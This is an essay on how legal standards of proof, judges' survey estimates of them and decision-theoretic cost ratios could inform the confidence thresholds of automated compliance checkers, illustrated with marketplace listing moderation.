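# Legal standards of proof as models for the confidence required in automated compliance verdicts

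## What a standard of proof is and why the law has several

A standard of proof is a rule about how strongly a party must establish a claim before a decision-maker may treat it as true. Courts need such rules because they must settle disputes about past events on incomplete evidence, and they require stronger proof where a wrong finding would do more harm. An automated compliance checker is a program that judges whether a text or an action broke a written rule. Its builder has a similar problem, so legal standards are an obvious place to look for a model.

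Suppose an online marketplace has the rule "Sellers may not claim that a product cures a disease", and a seller lists a herbal tea with the line "three cups a day and my arthritis was gone". The checker reports a 0.8 probability that the listing breaks the rule. Someone at the marketplace must decide whether 0.8 is enough to take the listing down, and should have a reason for accepting 0.8 but not, say, 0.6.

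A compliance verdict is a decision about whether an item broke a stated rule. A false flag is a verdict of violation on an item that complied, and a false pass is a verdict of compliance on an item that broke the rule. The checker flags an item when p, the probability that the item broke the rule, is at or above a threshold, p*. A checker can also abstain, giving no automatic verdict and usually sending the item to a person. A language-model judge is a language model used as a checker to decide whether an item meets a rule given in ordinary language.

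Reported probabilities are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that about 80% of all items given 0.8 are violations. If a marketplace removes 1,000 listings with that score, it removes about 200 that complied. If it leaves them all up, about 800 forbidden claims stay online. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other; reducing both requires better evidence about each listing. The base rate is the share of violations among all items checked, whatever their scores. If one listing in a hundred makes a forbidden claim, the base rate is 1%, however accurate the checker is.

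### Burden, standard and default

Ross points out in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* (2024) that a judge cannot end a case with a "maybe". The accused goes to prison or goes free, and a child at risk leaves the family home or stays in it. Legal systems therefore combine the standard of proof with a burden of proof, which determines which side loses if the standard is not met. Together they produce a default outcome. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden and the default is acquittal, so a "not guilty" verdict covers everyone from the plainly innocent to the defendant who the jury thinks probably did it.

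Lawyers also use "burden of proof" for the duty to produce some evidence. In *Burden of Proof*, an economic analysis of how strict proof requirements should be, Kaplow (2012) distinguishes this production burden from the persuasion burden. Only the persuasion burden, which concerns how convincing the evidence has to be, matters here.

How much the placement of the burden matters depends on the standard. Under the ordinary civil standard, where a claim must be more likely true than not, it affects the outcome only when the probabilities are exactly equal. Lord Denning stated the rule in a 1947 English case, *Miller v Minister of Pensions*, quoted in Schweizer (2013), *The civil standard of proof*: a party discharges the burden by showing that a thing is more probable than not, but not by leaving the probabilities equal. Under a stricter standard, the burden decides far more cases. If the marketplace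 requires a probability of 0.9, the placement of the burden determines the outcome for every item with p between 0.1 and 0.9. The tea listing at p = 0.8, for example, stays up if the marketplace has to prove the violation. It comes down if the seller has to prove compliance, as might happen where staff approve advertisements before they run, because the listing would then need a p of 0.1 or less.

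The U.S. Supreme Court case *In re Winship* (1970) shows that the standard of proof can decide the outcome. In 1967 a family court judge in New York found that a 12-year-old boy had opened a locker and stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. State law allowed a finding on a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the act was more likely than not. When the boy's lawyer remarked that the proof did not go beyond a reasonable doubt, the judge agreed and added, "Our statute says a preponderance and a preponderance it is." He placed the boy in a training school for 18 months, with possible extensions until the boy turned 18. Under the criminal standard, the same view of the evidence would have required the judge to find for the boy.

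### The three American standards

Preponderance of the evidence is the usual standard in American civil cases, including most disputes over money between private parties. The English equivalent is called the balance of probabilities. Criminal convictions require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the strictest standard.

Clear and convincing evidence is a standard between preponderance of the evidence and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Addington v. Texas* (1979), Chief Justice Burger wrote that some jurisdictions use it in civil suits over fraud and other near-criminal wrongs because they think a defendant's reputation deserves more protection than money does. He noted that it also applies when the government wants to deport people or strip them of citizenship. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), a survey of how American trial judges understand these phrases,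 adds medical decisions for patients who cannot decide for themselves and some decisions to detain a defendant before trial.

Judges apply weaker standards too, mostly at earlier stages. Reasonable articulable suspicion allows a police officer to stop someone briefly, and probable cause allows an arrest or a search. Legislators and courts state all of these standards in words, so researchers have had to ask judges what percentages they would put on them.

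### Two errors and their costs

The Supreme Court reversed the finding against the boy. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, began with the fact that an accused person may lose his liberty and, if convicted, will almost certainly lose his good name. He also thought criminal law would lose moral force if its standard of proof left people wondering whether courts were condemning the innocent. New York's highest court had called the difference between the two standards "tenuous". Brennan replied that the trial judge had been able to distinguish them, since he made a finding under one that he might not have made under the other.

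Justice Harlan agreed with the result in a separate concurrence, which later opinions and scholars often return to and which is especially useful for anyone designing a decision rule. He began by noting that a factfinder (the judge or jury who decides what happened) can never know a past event with certainty and can only form a stronger or weaker belief about what probably happened. A standard of proof is an attempt to instruct the factfinder how strong that belief should be for a given type of case. Factfinders will still sometimes be wrong, either by finding against a defendant who did nothing or by finding for a defendant who did what the other side alleges. Lowering the criminal standard to a preponderance would free fewer guilty people but convict many more innocent ones. Since the standard changes how often each error happens, Harlan concluded that the choice of standard should "reflect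 an assessment of the comparative social disutility of each".

The two main standards follow from this. In a private suit for damages, a mistaken verdict for the plaintiff is generally no worse than one for the defendant, so a preponderance is enough. In a criminal case, Harlan wrote that society regards convicting an innocent man as far worse than letting a guilty one go.

Harlan's reasoning supports choosing a threshold by the harm ratio, which is the harm of one false flag divided by the harm of one false pass. Somebody has to set this ratio by a value judgement, and a short calculation then converts it into a threshold. The harm ratio is easy to confuse with the error ratio, which is found by counting the false passes a system produces and dividing by the number of false flags. Choosing a threshold by the harm ratio does not guarantee a particular error ratio, because the error ratio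 also depends on which cases come in.

Kaplow finds the usual judicial justifications brief and unsatisfying, and suspects that much of the 50% mark's appeal comes from its being the only natural stopping point between 0 and 100. He also argues that high stakes do not by themselves justify a high standard in criminal cases, because they make mistaken acquittals worse as well as mistaken convictions. If both harms grow by the same factor, the balance between them does not change. This weakens Brennan's emphasis on how much the accused has at stake. It is less of a problem for Harlan, who compared the two errors with each other, although he offered no evidence for the comparison beyond a long-standing consensus.

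### Sharing the risk of error

In *Addington*, the Court considered a case that fitted neither pattern. A mother in Texas had petitioned to have her son committed indefinitely to a state mental hospital. The son conceded that he was mentally ill but disputed that he was dangerous. The jury had to apply a standard of "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence. The son demanded proof beyond a reasonable doubt, while the Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance was enough.

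Burger's opinion treats a standard of proof as a way to divide the risk of error between the parties. Under the preponderance standard, the litigants share that risk about equally, while in criminal cases society bears almost all of it. He held that a person facing indefinite confinement should not bear an equal share, because a wrongful commitment injures the individual far more than a wrongful release injures the state. Texas had no interest in confining people who were neither ill nor dangerous, so it was unclear what the state would gain from the lower standard.

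Burger gave two reasons for not requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt in commitment cases. First, doctors, relatives and friends keep watching a committed patient and can get a mistake corrected, while a sick person whom a court wrongly releases goes without treatment, so a false pass is worse here than in a criminal trial. Second, a criminal court usually decides whether somebody did a specific act, but a commitment court has to decide whether the facts add up to illness and danger, and psychiatrists themselves can seldom be certain of that. A standard that nobody can meet would keep the state from committing even patients who badly need care. The article *Clear but Unconvincing* argues that the Court should have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and that the unreliability of psychiatric opinion is a problem for experts and legislators to solve.

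Limits on what people can prove matter for written rules generally. Whether a listing breaks the rule "no listing may contain the word 'cure'" is a question of specific fact, but whether it breaks the rule "no listing may mislead" is closer to a psychiatric diagnosis. If competent reviewers disagree on half of the borderline listings, a marketplace that demands near certainty would hardly ever enforce the second rule against them, however harmful misleading claims are.

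Burger also acknowledged that little was known about the standards' effects. He found no directly relevant empirical studies of how jurors understand the three standards, and supposed that jurors understand the difference between the lowest and highest better than how either differs from the middle one. He defended a raised standard partly as a way to impress on the factfinder that the decision is serious.

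### Fixing the standard in advance

Three years later, in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same method to the termination of parental rights. New York let its courts permanently end parents' rights to their children on a "fair preponderance of the evidence", and a family court had done so for three of John and Annie Santosky's children. The Court held, five to four, that the Constitution requires at least clear and convincing evidence.

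Justice Blackmun's majority opinion compares the two errors in more detail than the earlier cases do. If a court wrongly refuses to end the parents' rights, the child remains in an uneasy status quo, usually foster care. If it wrongly ends them, it destroys a family needlessly, and in New York the decision was almost impossible to reverse. Blackmun noted that juvenile findings, civil commitment and deportation are all reversible to some degree, unlike the ending of parental rights. He also listed reasons such hearings were prone to error: the legal test was vague and left room for a judge's own values, the parents were often poor, and the state could try again after losing. He thought a higher standard would add little burden, since 35 states already used one. New York also required clear and convincing evidence for traffic infractions.

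The part of the opinion most useful for an automated checker may be the Court's refusal to let judges set the standard case by case. The parties and the factfinder must know at the outset how the risk of error will be divided, so the standard has to be set beforehand for a whole class of proceedings, based on the typical case. A marketplace would similarly set a threshold for each rule and publish it, or at least write it down, before any listing comes in. A moderator who settled on 0.75 only after looking at the tea and disliking the seller would be setting the standard case by case, which Blackmun ruled out.

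Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters, thought it a mistake to examine the standard of proof alone. New York's hearings had other protections, and a strict definition of neglect or an elaborate procedure might make up for a lower standard. Blackmun answered that notice, lawyers and hearings only put information before the factfinder, whereas the standard governs how sure the factfinder must then be. That is true but doesn't fully answer the objection, because the number of wrongful findings depends on the quality of the evidence as well as on the standard. A system with careful fact-gathering and a modest standard could do less damage than one with a severe standard and poor evidence.

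### The civil default and how to leave it

However, judges do not raise the standard whenever something important is at stake. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a food distributor's sales representatives had sued it for overtime pay. The company replied that they were "outside salesmen", whom federal law exempts from overtime. An employer has the burden of proving that exemption, and the trial court, following appellate precedent in its region, required clear and convincing evidence, which the company failed to provide. Every other federal appeals court to consider the question had required only a preponderance of the evidence. The Supreme Court unanimously agreed with those courts, ruling that the employer still had the burden of proof but had to meet only the ordinary standard.

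Justice Kavanaugh described preponderance as the default in American civil litigation and named the main grounds for departing from it. Congress may set a higher standard by statute. The Constitution may require one, as it did in Addington and Santosky. Courts may also require one in rare cases, ordinarily where the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual, such as taking away citizenship. Large sums of money do not justify a higher standard, and the Court has applied preponderance to securities fraud and to triple damages for patent infringement.

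The employees argued that fair wages serve the public, that workers cannot waive these rights, and that employers hold most of the evidence while the workers may be poor. Kavanaugh answered each point by comparison with other workplace law, especially the ban on employment discrimination, where the public stakes and the imbalance between the parties are similar and a preponderance is still enough. He declined to "choose sides in a policy debate". Legislators may therefore weigh errors in the way Harlan described, and the Court does so for whole classes of case under the Constitution. Otherwise the preponderance standard applies by default, and judges do not repeat the weighing in each ordinary civil suit.

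### Full conviction in civil-law countries

Much of continental Europe uses the same standard of proof in civil and criminal cases. Schweizer, who focuses on Germany and Switzerland, explains that the judge must be fully convinced in either kind of case. Germany's Federal Supreme Court lets the judge rely on the degree of certainty people need in practical affairs, which must put doubts to rest but need not rule out every possible one. According to the European e-Justice Portal, judges under the German code of civil procedure assess the evidence freely and decide for themselves whether an alleged fact is true. Engel (2009), in *Preponderance of the evidence versus intime conviction*, sees a deeper contrast between proof in the United States, which is meant to be objective, and proof on the continent, where the judge forms a personal conviction and takes personal responsibility for it.

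The requirement of near certainty has many exceptions, including preliminary injunctions and medical causation, which is hard to prove. American scholars have still found the system baffling, and Schweizer quotes two who wondered "how civilians can be so wrong", meaning civil-law lawyers. If mistakes for and against a plaintiff are equally serious, demanding near certainty from plaintiffs produces more mistakes in total. The gap between the civil-law and American standards may be smaller in practice than the doctrine suggests, since Schweizer estimated that Swiss judges are as likely to grant a claim as to reject it when their stated conviction is only 63%.

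### From the courtroom to the checker

If the marketplace used the American civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", it would remove the tea listing. The dispute is private, the seller loses some sales, no government is coercing anyone, and 0.8 is well above the threshold. But a civil court applies that standard after both sides have presented evidence and challenged each other's. The checker reached 0.8 after reading one line of text, without hearing from the seller.

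In other respects, an automated checker has advantages over a court. Harlan quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, who observed that nobody had yet found a way to measure the intensity of human belief. A checker outputs a number, which its builders can test against listings whose status they know. They can also let it abstain on hard items and set p* to any value, whereas a court has three phrases. The parts of legal practice that seem easiest to adopt are a stated default, a threshold fixed in advance for each class of rule, and Harlan's comparison of the two errors to justify that threshold. It is harder to say whether the phrases can be adopted too, because a designer who wants to program "clear and convincing" first has to know what probability, if any, the people who use those words have in mind.

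## What probabilities judges and jurors attach to the standards

Researchers have asked American judges what probabilities they attach to the standards of proof since the late 1960s, and the average answers have changed little. On average, judges put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at about 90%, clear and convincing evidence at about 75%, and a preponderance of the evidence somewhat above 50%. Individual judges' answers vary a good deal, and jurors appear to set the civil standard much higher than judges do.

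### The surveys of judges

Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, reported a postal survey of 1,200 state and federal trial judges across the United States, about a third of whom replied. The survey asked them to express "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a probability on a scale from 0 to 10, marked in half points. The mean answer was 8.9. The most common answer was 10, meaning certainty, which 106 of 347 judges chose although no court demands it. The mean for a preponderance of the evidence was 6.1, and more than half of the judges chose 5.5, the first mark above an even chance.

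Judge Jack Weinstein polled his colleagues on the federal trial court for the Eastern District of New York while deciding *United States v. Fatico* (1978). Daniel Fatico had pleaded guilty, and the government sought a longer sentence by alleging that he belonged to an organized-crime family. Weinstein had to decide what standard of proof that allegation must meet. Nine of the ten judges in the poll gave a percentage for reasonable doubt: 76, 80, 85 (four of them), 90 (two) and 95. Weinstein himself suggested 95% or more. One judge put "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence, a stricter version of the intermediate standard, at 90%, higher than the same judge's figure for reasonable doubt.

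In 1981 McCauliff sent every federal judge, including the retired ones, a questionnaire asking for a percentage for each of nine legal phrases, and 195 filled it in (*Burdens of Proof*, 1982). Twenty-one judges put reasonable doubt at 100%. One of them explained that proof beyond a reasonable doubt must leave 0% reasonable doubt. That is true, but it doesn't give a probability of guilt, so some of the 100% answers in these surveys may reflect a different reading of the question. The judges also gave "preponderance of the evidence" a higher average (55.3%) than "more probable than not" (52.6%), although the law defines one as the other.

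*Legal Standards By The Numbers* is the most recent of these surveys. Between December 2007 and April 2012, 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, answered in five-point steps at training conferences that the National Judicial College sponsored. Almost all the judges present took part, so the response rate was higher than in the postal surveys, but judges who attend training courses are not a random sample either.

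The table gives mean answers, except for Weinstein's poll, where it gives the range. The figures in brackets are standard deviations, which measure how far individual answers lie from the mean.

| Survey | Respondents | Preponderance | Clear and convincing | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Mahan | about 350 judges | 61% | not asked | 89% |
| Simon and Mahan | 69 jurors | 77% | not asked | 79% |
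| Simon and Mahan | 88 students | 76% | not asked | 89% |
| *Fatico* | 10 judges | just over 50% | 60% to 75% | 76% to 95% |
| McCauliff | 195 federal judges | 55.3% | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| *Legal Standards By The Numbers* | 124 judges | 54.4% (5.4) | 73.4% (10.6) | 90.1% (7.0) |

In the 2016 article, judges' answers barely differed by whether they were elected or appointed, experienced or new, or heard mostly criminal cases. Their answers were much less orderly for the weaker standards that apply before trial. The mean for probable cause was 49.7%, close to the 54.4% for a preponderance. The law treats probable cause as clearly lower, and the District of Columbia's highest court has said that an officer's belief need not be more likely true than false. The article suggests that the name misleads judges, since "probable" sounds like "more likely than not". The standard deviation for probable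 cause was 16.6 points, three times that for a preponderance, so many judges must have placed it well above or well below one half. A designer who wanted to use "probable cause" as the trigger for a milder action would therefore have no agreed figure to adopt.

### The same evidence before different judges

Suppose that Weinstein's nine colleagues hear the same criminal case and all put the probability of guilt at 0.87. If each applies the percentage he or she gave as the threshold for conviction, six convict and three acquit. The verdict would then depend on which of them tried the case, even though they all agree on the probability of guilt.

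Judges would also disagree about the tea listing from the previous section, at p = 0.8. In Simon and Mahan's survey, 31% of judges set reasonable doubt at 8 out of 10 or lower, so they would have to call the violation proved even by the criminal standard. But all the judges in Weinstein's poll who gave a figure for "clear and convincing" put it below 0.8, so they would agree that the listing meets the intermediate standard.

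Weinstein wrote that in almost all criminal cases, guilt is so clear or the doubt so great that disagreement over the exact figure doesn't matter. He guessed from experience that the difference between 80% and 99% might change the result in no more than one case in ten. His guess concerns cases that prosecutors had already chosen to bring. A checker that reads every listing on a marketplace works without that selection, so the share of borderline items could be larger or smaller.

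Survey answers may also exaggerate the disagreement. Two judges who would convict in the same cases might describe their confidence with different numbers, since neither puts a number on it at work. Several of McCauliff's respondents told her that percentages are mechanical, that judges do not think in them, and that the only meaningful question is whether the factfinder is satisfied.

### Jurors

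Simon and Mahan also tested 69 people on jury duty in Champaign County, Illinois, and 88 sociology students. Both groups heard a recording of a homicide trial, deliberated in small groups, and then answered the same questions as the judges. The students agreed with the judges about reasonable doubt, while the jurors set it about one point lower. Both groups were far from the judges on a preponderance. The jurors' mean was 7.7 out of 10, almost the same as their 7.9 for reasonable doubt, so they would require nearly as much proof from someone suing over an unpaid bill as from a prosecutor. A third of the jurors wanted more than 8 out of 10 for a preponderance, so they would leave the tea listing up even under the civil standard.

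The probability jurors required also varied with the offense, from an average of 7.4 for petty larceny to 8.6 for murder, although the law applies the same standard of proof to both. The judges' averages for the two crimes differed by only half a point.

Jurors may not apply the thresholds they state. Before deliberating, half of the listeners gave a verdict immediately, while the others first estimated the probability that the defendant had done it. Jurors who estimated first convicted less often (38% against 51%), as did students (9% against 20%). With only 37 and 32 jurors in the groups, chance could explain the jurors' difference, though the students differed in the same direction. Simon and Mahan had not expected the effect and thought that naming a number made people more cautious. Yet the jurors who named a number and then voted to convict had put guilt at only 6.8 on average, more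 than a point below what jurors later said they required.

Those later answers call for caution because they came from people who had already reached a verdict. Earlier research had shown that people shift their reading of the evidence toward the outcome they favor. *Adjusting Legal Standards*, by Lavie, Ganor and Feldman, suggests that they may well shift their reading of the standard too, so that a juror who has decided for the plaintiff remembers it as lower.

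### Giving mock jurors a number

In 1985 Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton published the kind of study that Chief Justice Burger had been unable to find for *Addington*. They gave students the same mock case and changed only the instruction on the standard of proof. Some students got the usual legal definitions and others got a percentage (51%, 71% or 91%). *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019), which argues for numerical instructions, sets out the results. The figures are the shares of verdicts against the defendant.

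| Standard | Legal definition | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance (51%) | 31% | 66% |
| Clear and convincing (71%) | 38% | 52% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt (91%) | 43% | 31% |

Students who were given the standards as percentages found against the defendant less often when the standard was stricter. Students who were given legal definitions did so more often when the standard was stricter, although the differences were not statistically significant. Those who heard the civil standard in words found against the defendant as rarely as those told to be 91% sure. This fits the Illinois jurors, who also took "preponderance" to mean something close to the criminal standard.

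Two experiments count against Pi and colleagues' conclusion that verbal standards have no measurable effect on jurors at all. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes a 1976 experiment by Norbert Kerr and others with 645 students, in which those told that a reasonable doubt was essentially any doubt convicted least often. In a 1996 experiment by Irwin Horowitz and Laird Kirkpatrick, with 480 jury-eligible adults in six-person juries, the wording of the instruction also influenced verdicts. Their subjects put the prosecution's burden at only 61%. Both experiments compared different wordings of one standard, whereas Kagehiro and Stanton compared the three standards with each other. A small survey of jurors reported in the Second Circuit's *Vargas v. Keane* (1996) found less effect from wording. The average probability needed to convict ranged from 79.4% to 93.9% across the definitions of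 reasonable doubt tested, though the sample was too small for a firm conclusion, according to the opinion.

The evidence on mixing words with numbers is also inconsistent. According to Pi and colleagues, combining the two in Kagehiro and Stanton's second experiment removed the benefit of the numbers, perhaps because the legal definition came first. But a later review, Kagehiro's *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* (1990), reports that combined definitions worked as intended. She suggests that a percentage is clearer than a phrase because it falls on a scale whose ends everyone knows. Someone who hears "71%" knows it is nearer to 50 than to 100, while the phrase "clear and convincing" doesn't show what lies above or below it.

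In these experiments, verdicts followed the order of the standards when the standards were given as numbers, but we can't tell whether a student who heard "91%" convicted at 0.91, because nobody knows how probable guilt was in the mock case or how probable each student thought it. Pi and colleagues accept that jurors might apply a figure inaccurately and propose to correct for it. If jurors always acted at nine-tenths of the stated threshold, a judge who wanted 80% would tell them about 89%. Engineers similarly correct a checker whose scores are consistently too high or too low. The correction works only if the error is consistent and someone has measured it. In 2019, Pi and colleagues still relied mainly on the 1985 experiments.

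### The dispute in the courts

American appeals courts have mostly refused to state reasonable doubt as a number. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), a Nevada trial judge told prospective jurors that, on a scale of zero to ten, probable cause was about one, the civil standard was just over five, and reasonable doubt was "seven and a half, if you had to put it on ...". The Nevada Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It called reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative" and warned that any attempt to quantify it could lower the prosecution's burden and would probably confuse jurors.

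The number itself was part of the problem, because a juror who took 7.5 literally would convict at a probability well below the 90% that judges give on average. The Nevada court also objects to verbal descriptions, because a state statute defines reasonable doubt and forbids any other definition. In *Collins v. State* (1995), the court reversed convictions for sexual assault and kidnapping after a judge had described the standard as "a little stronger than preponderance of the evidence".

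The District of Columbia Court of Appeals came close to putting a number on reasonable doubt in *In re As.H.* (2004). Several young men had robbed a woman at night in August 1998. Almost a month later, she picked a 16-year-old boy, a stranger to her, out of nine photographs. She rated her certainty as "seven or eight" on a scale of one to ten, and repeated that rating in court. The trial judge found the boy guilty with no other evidence against him. The appeals court reversed, two to one. Judge Schwelb, writing for the majority, reasoned that seven or eight out of ten left a 20% to 30% possibility of innocence, which amounted to a reasonable doubt as a matter of law.

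Schwelb supported this with Simon and Mahan's survey, which he knew from a summary in an evidence treatise. He read it as showing that very few judges, if any, would accept 80% as proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and that all would reject 70%. But the full distribution shows that nearly a third of the judges set the threshold at 80% or lower, and 8% set it at 70% or lower. He also cited Weinstein's poll, which supports him better, since at most two of the nine judges would have been satisfied.

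Judge Farrell dissented and called the effort to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". He argued that people with the same conviction translate it into different numbers, and that one person's number may change from one moment to the next. The victim had said she was "very certain" and had used seven or eight to express that. If she had said 85%, her answer would have fallen within the range given by Weinstein's judges. Schwelb agreed in a footnote that reasonable doubt is hard to quantify, but thought that a sole witness this unsure still raised a reasonable doubt.

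Farrell's point about the witness is stronger than his point about the standard. The witness said "eight" to describe how she felt, and treating that as an 80% probability of guilt assumes that witnesses who say "eight" are right about 80% of the time. Nobody had tested that assumption, and the majority noted that the most positive eyewitness is not necessarily the most reliable. Likewise, a language-model judge's score of 0.8 for a listing can't be treated as an 80% probability until somebody checks such scores against the facts.

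Judge Richard Posner argued against percentages in a concurring opinion in *United States v. Hall* (1988). He thought jurors might understand "beyond a reasonable doubt" better than any other legal term, but Kagehiro and Stanton's results do not support this. He called some of the survey figures ridiculously low, in particular the 76% in Weinstein's poll and a 50% in McCauliff's. He calculated that with a 76% threshold, about 24 of every 100 convicted defendants might be innocent if prosecutors did no screening. If the probabilities are calibrated, that is an upper limit, because every convicted defendant would have at least a 76% probability of guilt, and any with a higher probability would lower the innocent share.

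His main argument is that, except in rare cases that depend entirely on statistical evidence such as a paternity test, nobody can measure the probability that a defendant is guilty, so a jury's estimate "would float free of check and context". He wrote that numbers help investors, gamblers and scientists but are unlikely to help jurors.

On the other side, Harry Saunders argued in 2005 that equal treatment requires expressing the standard as a number. As *Legal Standards By The Numbers* recounts, he held that two juries can see the same facts and reach opposite verdicts only because they understand the standard differently, which denies defendants the equal protection of the laws. He trained 130 business professionals in probability and then asked what reasonable doubt meant to them, and their answers ranged from 50% to 99.9%. The result supports his complaint about the phrase, but it also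 suggests that people trained in probability still disagree about what the phrase means. Only an official number could make them agree, and jurors could still disagree about the evidence.

### Three separate claims about numbers

Participants in this dispute often conflate three claims: that the standards have numerical equivalents, that judges should tell jurors what those are, and that a machine needs a number. One can accept some of these claims and reject others, as Posner did. *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) describes his model of factfinding, in which jurors hold probabilities, revise them as evidence comes in, and convict above a threshold. In the same work he made clear that he was not proposing to instruct juries this way. He used probability to judge whether rules of evidence were sensible, which does not require giving jurors a percentage.

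The surveys give moderate support to expressing the standards as numbers. Judges' averages for the three trial standards have been stable over forty years and come in the right order, but one judge may place a phrase at 76% and another at 95%, so each phrase corresponds to a range. Whether courts should tell jurors a number depends on how people respond to instructions, and the experiments support doing so more than the courts do. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) presents *McCullough* to AI researchers as evidence that the law has declined to quantify reasonable doubt. That is correct, but the Nevada court was ruling on what a judge may say to a jury and did not consider how much confidence a program should require.

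If a program compares a score with a cutoff, someone has to translate "clear and convincing" into a number. Designers can avoid writing one down by giving the phrase to a language-model judge and asking only for a verdict, but the model will still flag some items and pass others. With enough labeled examples, they could estimate the strength of evidence at which its verdicts change.

Several objections to numerical standards of proof depend on human jurors and do not apply in the same way to an automated cutoff. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe feared that jurors would mishandle statistics, for instance by giving weight to a defendant's left-handedness because killers were slightly more often left-handed. With an automated cutoff, no juror has to do arithmetic, although a language-model judge can still make such a mistake when producing its score. Weinstein quoted the medieval philosopher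 Maimonides, who warned that judges allowed to punish on a high probability would come to accept successively lower ones. An automated cutoff stays the same until somebody changes it. Tribe also thought there might be something immoral about a juror who convicts while telling himself that there is one chance in twenty of innocence. A program does not have that thought, but a designer who chooses a cutoff of 0.95 accepts that risk for thousands of people at once.

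Posner's objection about check and context applies to machines as much as to jurors, unless builders have tested the machines' scores. The complaint of McCauliff's judges that some findings are matters of quality, not quantity, also applies to machines, at least for a rule such as "no listing may mislead". No survey can determine which number a marketplace should enter. The average of 90% reflects what American judges say about criminal trials. A marketplace that copied it would be treating a wrongly removed listing as nine times as harmful as a forbidden claim left online.

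## Deriving a threshold from the costs of the two errors

A marketplace that can say how much worse one error is than the other can find its threshold with a short calculation. John Kaplan published the calculation for trials in 1968, in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process*, and Alan Cullison derived it independently in 1969. Both used decision theory, which recommends the option with the lowest expected cost when the outcome is uncertain. An expected cost is a cost multiplied by its probability. Writers on the subject usually call the harm ratio the cost ratio, and they count any harm as a cost, not only lost money.

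### The calculation

If the checker flags an item, it makes a mistake only if the item complied, which has probability 1 − p. Flagging therefore has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false flag), where C stands for the cost of one such error. Passing the item is a mistake only if the item broke the rule, so the expected cost of passing is p × C(false pass). Flagging is at least as good as passing when

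(1 − p) × C(false flag) ≤ p × C(false pass).

Moving every term that contains p to the right-hand side and dividing gives the threshold:

p ≥ C(false flag) / (C(false flag) + C(false pass)) = p*.

If a false flag does R times as much harm as a false pass, p* equals R / (R + 1). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) states the same rule in odds, so the checker flags when p / (1 − p) exceeds R. The tea listing, at p = 0.8, has odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. The marketplace should remove it unless wrongly removing a listing does more than four times as much harm as leaving a forbidden claim online.

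Lawyers usually take their cost ratio from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Kaplan's formula turns a cost ratio of 10 into a threshold of 91% (Jellema 2025, *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*). Voltaire put the number of guilty people at two and Benjamin Franklin put it at a hundred, which as cost ratios would give thresholds of 67% and 99%. However, Blackstone was counting people, so his maxim could also describe an error ratio (wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions), which does not determine a threshold.

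The table applies the formula to three decisions that a marketplace might automate. The cost ratios are invented.

| Decision | Cost ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Close the account of a seller who makes medical claims | 10:1 | 0.91 |
| Remove a mass-produced item from the handmade section | 1:1 | 0.50 |
| Block the sale of a phone charger that may be a recalled model | 1:10 | 0.09 |

A seller who loses an account by mistake may lose a livelihood, so closing an account requires strong proof. With a 0.8 probability of a violation, the tea seller would keep the account even if the listing were removed. In the handmade section, wrongly excluding an honest craftsman harms him about as much as admitting a mass-produced rival harms the other craftsmen, so "more likely than not" is enough for exclusion.

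For the charger, a mistaken block loses one sale, while a mistaken pass may cause a fire. The marketplace should block a charger with a score of 0.15, even though it probably complied. Blocking 1,000 such chargers would produce 850 mistakes at one unit of loss each, for a total of 850, compared with 1,500 for letting them through, which would produce 150 mistakes at ten units each.

### The cost ratios behind judges' percentages

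The calculation also works in reverse: a threshold of p* implies a cost ratio of p* / (1 − p*). In *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, judges put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 90.1% on average, which implies a cost ratio of about 9.1. Their average of 73.4% for clear and convincing evidence implies 2.8, and their 54.4% for a preponderance implies 1.2. The Illinois jurors who wanted 77% under the civil standard would be treating a mistaken award of damages as more than three times as harmful as a mistaken refusal.

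Small differences between high thresholds imply large differences in how the two errors are weighted. A threshold of 95% treats a wrongful conviction as 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and a threshold of 99% treats it as 99 times as bad. Judge Weinstein's colleagues gave figures from 76% to 95% for reasonable doubt, so the strictest judge implicitly gave a wrongful conviction six times as much relative weight as the most lenient did. Judges who answered 100% would need an infinite ratio. Volokh (1997), in *n Guilty Men*, notes that the command in Exodus not to slay the innocent can imply such a ratio. A court that applied the command literally could convict nobody, because evidence never makes guilt completely certain.

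The judges gave percentages, not costs, so these ratios describe their views only if they choose thresholds the way Kaplan recommended. Jellema describes a 1981 study in which Nagel, Lamm and Neef asked people directly how they compared false convictions with false acquittals. Some answers implied a surprisingly low threshold for reasonable doubt, and some respondents changed their answers once they learned this. A designer who asks colleagues for a cost ratio should therefore show them the threshold it produces before relying on the ratio.

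### When correct verdicts matter too

The short formula appears to ignore correct verdicts, which also have good and bad effects. A fuller version, which Jellema sets out, gives each of the four possible outcomes a utility, U, a number for how good or bad it is compared with the others. For a checker, the formula is

p* = [U(correct pass) − U(false flag)] / {[U(correct pass) − U(false flag)] + [U(correct flag) − U(false pass)]}.

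The threshold also depends on the value given to correct verdicts, as the legal scholar Erik Lillquist illustrated for criminal trials in 2002. He gave a correct acquittal a utility of 0, a correct conviction 1, a false acquittal −1 and a false conviction −10. The threshold is then 10 / (10 + 2), or 83%. Larry Laudan and Harry Saunders collected several proposals that also treat a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal but value correct verdicts differently. Jellema reports that the proposals' thresholds ranged from 55% to 95%.

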